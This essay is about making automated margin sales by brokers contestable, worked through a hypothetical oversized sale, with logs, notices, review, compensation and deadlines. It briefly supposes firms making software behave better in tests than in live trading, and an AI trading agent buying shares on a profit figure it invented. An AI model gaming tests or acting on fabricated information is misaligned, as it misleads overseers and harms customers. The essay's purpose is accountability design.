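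*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) draws on earlier research to give designers a checklist of five features for the system and six practices for the people who build and run it. A log of the inputs, the decision rules and the state of the model at the time of each decision is one of the simplest items on the list and would help most in trading. Alfrink and co-authors wrote in *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) that nobody had validated the checklist and that it lacked examples for practitioners.

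*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score from 0 to 1 for how contestable a system is, and applies it to radiology, credit scoring and news recommendations, but not to brokers. It gives trading bots as an example of systems too fast to challenge in real time, and suggests auditing very fast systems after the event. The score gives a weight of 30% to explainability and only 7% to how easy it is to contest a decision, so a broker whose complaints process failed every test of ease could still score 0.93.

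The evidence that records matter more than explanations comes from *Beyond Explanation*, which covers 168 legal cases in seven areas, including credit and hiring but not trading. Among the cases that had ended, people with some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people with none succeeded in 1 of 11. According to the paper, this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, since strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. Still, detailed explanations made no visible difference to the success of people who already had evidence.

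### A sale that was four times too large

Suppose a customer holds $20,000 of shares and owes her broker $12,000. The broker requires her own stake, or equity, to be at least 25% of the shares' value. The shares fall to $15,500, leaving her $3,500 of equity, or 22.6%. The software should sell $1,500 of shares to repay part of the loan, but it sells $6,000.

| | Before the sale | After selling $1,500 | After selling $6,000 |
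| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares | $15,500 | $14,000 | $9,500 |
| Loan | $12,000 | $10,500 | $6,000 |
| Equity | $3,500 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Equity as a share of the holdings | 22.6% | 25% | 36.8% |

Her equity is $3,500 either way, ignoring fees and any effect on the share price. She hasn't lost money yet, but she no longer owns $4,500 of shares she wanted to keep.

Several things could have led to a $6,000 sale:

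- The software missed a $1,125 repayment she had made the day before, so it used a loan of $13,125. With a 25% requirement, each extra dollar of debt leads to four extra dollars of sales.
- The software sent the correct order, for $1,500, four times.
- The broker had raised its requirement to just under 37%, so the sale was correct.

The total on her statement would be the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, someone needs a record of the calculation.

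### A record that someone can replay

The record should include everything the software used: the number of shares and their prices, the loan balance, the requirement in force and the software version. It should also include the sale amount the software calculated and each order it sent. Anyone with these figures can repeat the calculation.

Suppose the software sold too much because it missed the customer's $1,125 repayment. For a loan of $13,125, the formula gives a sale of $6,000, which is what the software sold. But the broker's cash ledger shows that the repayment had arrived and that she owed $12,000, for which the formula gives a sale of $1,500. Together, the log and the ledger prove the $4,500 excess without anyone having to read the source code.

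The proof also depends on a published rule. If the contract lets a broker liquidate "in its sole discretion", as Batchelar's did, the customer can't compare the sale with an agreed figure. A broker may have a good reason to sell more than the minimum, because otherwise a small further fall would trigger another sale, but it can tell customers this beforehand. If the broker had promised to restore equity to 30%, the correct sale would have been about $3,833 and the excess about $2,167.

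AI trading agents need a fuller record, because an agent may respond differently when given the same instruction again. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes an auditable chain from the source data through the recommendation, decision and action to the action's effect, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. For a customer's agent, this would mean recording what it read, what it proposed, whether the customer approved and what it bought.

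The broker keeps the record, so the broker could lose or change it. Sending the customer a copy at the time of the sale would make later changes easy to detect. *Beyond Explanation* proposes that missing evidence count against the firm. It also proposes that firms keep logs for three years, but customers of US brokers have six years to bring a claim.

### Telling the customer something she can check

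If there is time, the broker should notify the customer before the sale. She could have covered the shortfall by depositing $375, and the shares would have had to fall another 22.6% before they were worth less than the loan. In a calm market, the broker could have waited an hour for her answer.

A useful message after the sale would give the loan balance, the value of the shares, the required percentage, the amount the software needed to sell and the amount it sold. The customer would probably recognise that a loan balance of $13,125 was wrong, because she had just made a repayment. If the software had instead sent the order four times, she could see that it sold $6,000 of shares when it needed to sell only $1,500.

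Huang and Grote point out that the person affected has to find the error in an individual decision, whereas developers have to show that the model as a whole is reliable. With the message, the customer still has to find the error, but she can do so by checking five numbers.

The broker should test the message by planting wrong figures and counting how many customers notice, because the explanation people found most satisfying in the FCA's experiment also led to the most mistakes. The test should also include correct messages, to show how often customers object to a sale that was right.

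### Who checks the sale, and what the customer gets

The first check should be automatic. Before an order goes out, a separate program could calculate the necessary sale from the loan balance in the ledger and compare it with the order. Alfrink and colleagues describe a more independent version, in which a second system outside the firm checks the decisions and passes any disagreement to a person.

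If the customer disputes the sale, someone outside the team that runs the margin software should review it. The reviewer needs both records, enough time to compare them and the authority to reverse the trade.

Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* warns that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. This is a good reason, in a case like this one, to have the reviewer decide only whether the $1,125 arrived before the sale and leave the rest to the formula. If the broker still refuses to correct the error, the customer can take the same records to an arbitrator or an ombudsman.

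Compensation should put the customer where she would have been without the error. Suppose the shares have risen by 10% by the time the broker corrects the error. Buying back the shares that shouldn't have been sold costs $4,950. The customer takes back the $4,500 of debt that the extra sale repaid, and the broker pays the remaining $450. She then has $15,400 of shares and owes $10,500, as she would if the software had sold the right amount.

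The remedy also needs a deadline. One model is US law on credit card disputes, which Redo's *The Fair Credit Billing Act, and your warning* summarises. Customers have 60 days after an error first appears on a statement to report it. The card issuer must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most.

Ninety days is too long to wait for an answer when the share price changes every second. A broker can rerun a margin calculation in moments, so it could answer a challenge within one trading day unless the facts were in dispute. If it missed that deadline, it could restore the shares provisionally and resolve the challenge afterwards.

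### Correcting the error for everyone

The software probably missed other customers' repayments too. The broker can search for every sale in which the loan balance in the log differed from the one in the ledger. If it finds 40 such sales but only one customer has complained, it can use the same formula to calculate the excess for the other 39 and compensate those customers without asking them to file a claim. If the fault lay in an algorithm that many brokers used, order tags like those SEBI requires in India would help find the affected trades.

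Several of the submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied warned against leaving all the work to the people harmed, and KPMG's Future AI Forum wanted organisations to look for harm themselves. Alfrink and colleagues suggest publishing individual appeals so that people can compare their treatment and find others in the same position. A short public notice that the software had missed repayments on certain dates might reach customers the broker's search had overlooked.

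Automatically extending a successful complaint to every affected customer makes an error more expensive to admit. If all 40 customers had each lost $450, upholding the first complaint would cost the broker $18,000. The reviewer's employer would then have a strong reason to reject a $450 claim. A regulator could counter this by regularly checking a sample of rejected complaints.

### Where people should step in

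A contestable service doesn't need a person at every step, and the right place for one differs from decision to decision.

| Decision | Where people come in | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing new margin software or changing its formula | Staff approve it beforehand | It is rare, and a mistake affects every later sale |
| Selling a large holding in a calm market | The customer gets a chance to pay, or staff approve the sale | It may be impossible to undo, and there is time to ask |
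| Selling shares in a fast-falling market | Software acts within automatic limits, and staff review the sale afterwards | Waiting could leave the loan uncovered |
| Routing orders and making small rebalancing trades | Staff review samples and totals later | These trades are frequent, and compensation can usually put a mistake right |

In the example, an automatic limit based on the ledger would have stopped the sale at $1,500, which no human could have done in a fast market. A person is more useful earlier, when the firm decides how quickly repayments must reach the margin software.

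### Secrets, gaming and cost

Brokers may object that these records would expose trade secrets. The objection is weak for margin sales, since the customer would see only her own figures and a rule the broker ought to publish anyway. It is stronger for an order router or a trading model, which may be valuable because competitors don't know how it works.

*Beyond Explanation*, like Huang and Grote, proposes letting people test a system with "what if" questions, so the firm wouldn't have to reveal how it works. If even the answers are sensitive, the firm could show the system to a trusted third party, as Alfrink and colleagues suggest.

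Customers could misuse such tests. A trader who learned exactly when a broker's software would sell other customers' shares could trade ahead of it. *Beyond Explanation* would allow each person at most 50 queries, and only after a decision had gone against them. This would make it hard to reconstruct a complicated model, but it wouldn't protect a simple threshold. Someone could find a threshold between 0% and 100% to within a tenth of a percentage point in ten queries by halving the range each time. Fraud checks therefore need stricter treatment, and the paper would allow only licensed representatives to test them.

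Firms could also cheat by making their software behave better in tests than in live trading. Replaying a real sale is harder to fake because the result has to match the trades on the customer's statement.

The cost of handling disputes depends mainly on staff time. Suppose a broker's software makes 10,000 margin sales a year, customers dispute 5% of them and each dispute takes half an hour to review. The reviews would take 250 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost $25,000, or $2.50 per sale. Disputes about AI agents would cost much more, because someone would have to read the conversation and work out what the customer meant.

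Small brokers would also have to spread the cost of building the system over fewer customers. Adobe similarly warned in its submission in Australia that compulsory internal reviews could burden small businesses. Small brokers could reduce the building cost by sharing a replay tool.

### The customer who contests only her losses

A more serious objection is that customers would contest a faulty trade only when it cost them money. If the shares rise by 10% after the $6,000 sale, the customer claims $450. If they fall by 10%, she says nothing and is $450 better off than if the software had worked properly. The error has in effect given her a free option to reverse the extra sale if that benefits her.

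The value of this option depends on how long she can wait. Suppose the $4,500 of shares typically moves by 2%, or $90, a day and is as likely to rise as to fall. If price changes follow a bell curve, a person who collects the gains and bears none of the losses makes about 0.4 times the typical move on average, or $36. Typical moves grow with the square root of time, so the option would be worth about $165 if she can wait a month and $570 if she can wait a year.

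A short deadline therefore removes most of the problem. The broker could offer to restore the shares and the debt on the original terms, and give her five trading days to decide. The option would then be worth about $80, a reasonable price for the broker's own mistake if the alternative is penalising a customer who was on holiday. If she didn't reply, the broker would pay any loss measured on the fifth day.

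The five days should start only when the broker has sent her accurate figures. A broker that hid an error for a year would then bear the cost of the delay.

The review should also cover all of the customer's trades that the same fault affected. If three of them cost her $100 each and two gained her $80 each, she should receive her net loss of $140, not $300.

Another reply to the objection is that reviewers should judge whether the software followed the right process, whatever the result. This deals well with bad luck. If the software had sold exactly $1,500 of shares and they had then risen by 10%, the customer would have missed a gain of $150 but would have no claim. Someone who disputed every losing trade would succeed only when there had been a fault.

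But a narrow idea of process would excuse the broker in the example, because the software correctly applied its formula to the balance it had. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish between a decision that the evidence supports and one that is right. They argue that a student who didn't cheat should be able to overturn a school's decision that she did, even if the school had good evidence. Likewise, the customer owed $12,000 whatever the software had on file. The later share price is different, because the broker never promised that the shares would fall after it sold them.

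The process itself may be bad. A broker could adopt a rule that sells all of a customer's shares whenever her equity drops below 25%, and follow it perfectly. A reviewer who could only check whether the broker followed the rule would have to approve the sale.

A firm can also follow a good complaints process and still get the answer wrong. The Fair Credit Billing Act, the US law on disputed card charges, focuses on creditors' procedure for reviewing disputes, according to Law360 (2024). Procedural rules protect customers whose complaints a firm would otherwise ignore, but a broker could acknowledge a complaint on time, assign a reviewer and still overlook the missing $1,125.

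A better test is what a reasonable, published rule would have required, given the facts at the time of the sale. The later price would matter only for calculating compensation. Customers could keep quiet about faulty trades that made money, so the deadline would still be needed.

When a customer gives an AI agent an open-ended instruction, there may be no single correct trade, so a review has to give more weight to how the agent made its decision than to the result. If she tells it to invest $200 in something promising and the shares fall, the loss alone doesn't show that the agent made a mistake. A reviewer can check whether the agent stayed within her limits, asked for approval when it was supposed to and relied on real information. If it bought the shares because of a profit figure it had invented, it made a mistake even if the price then went up.
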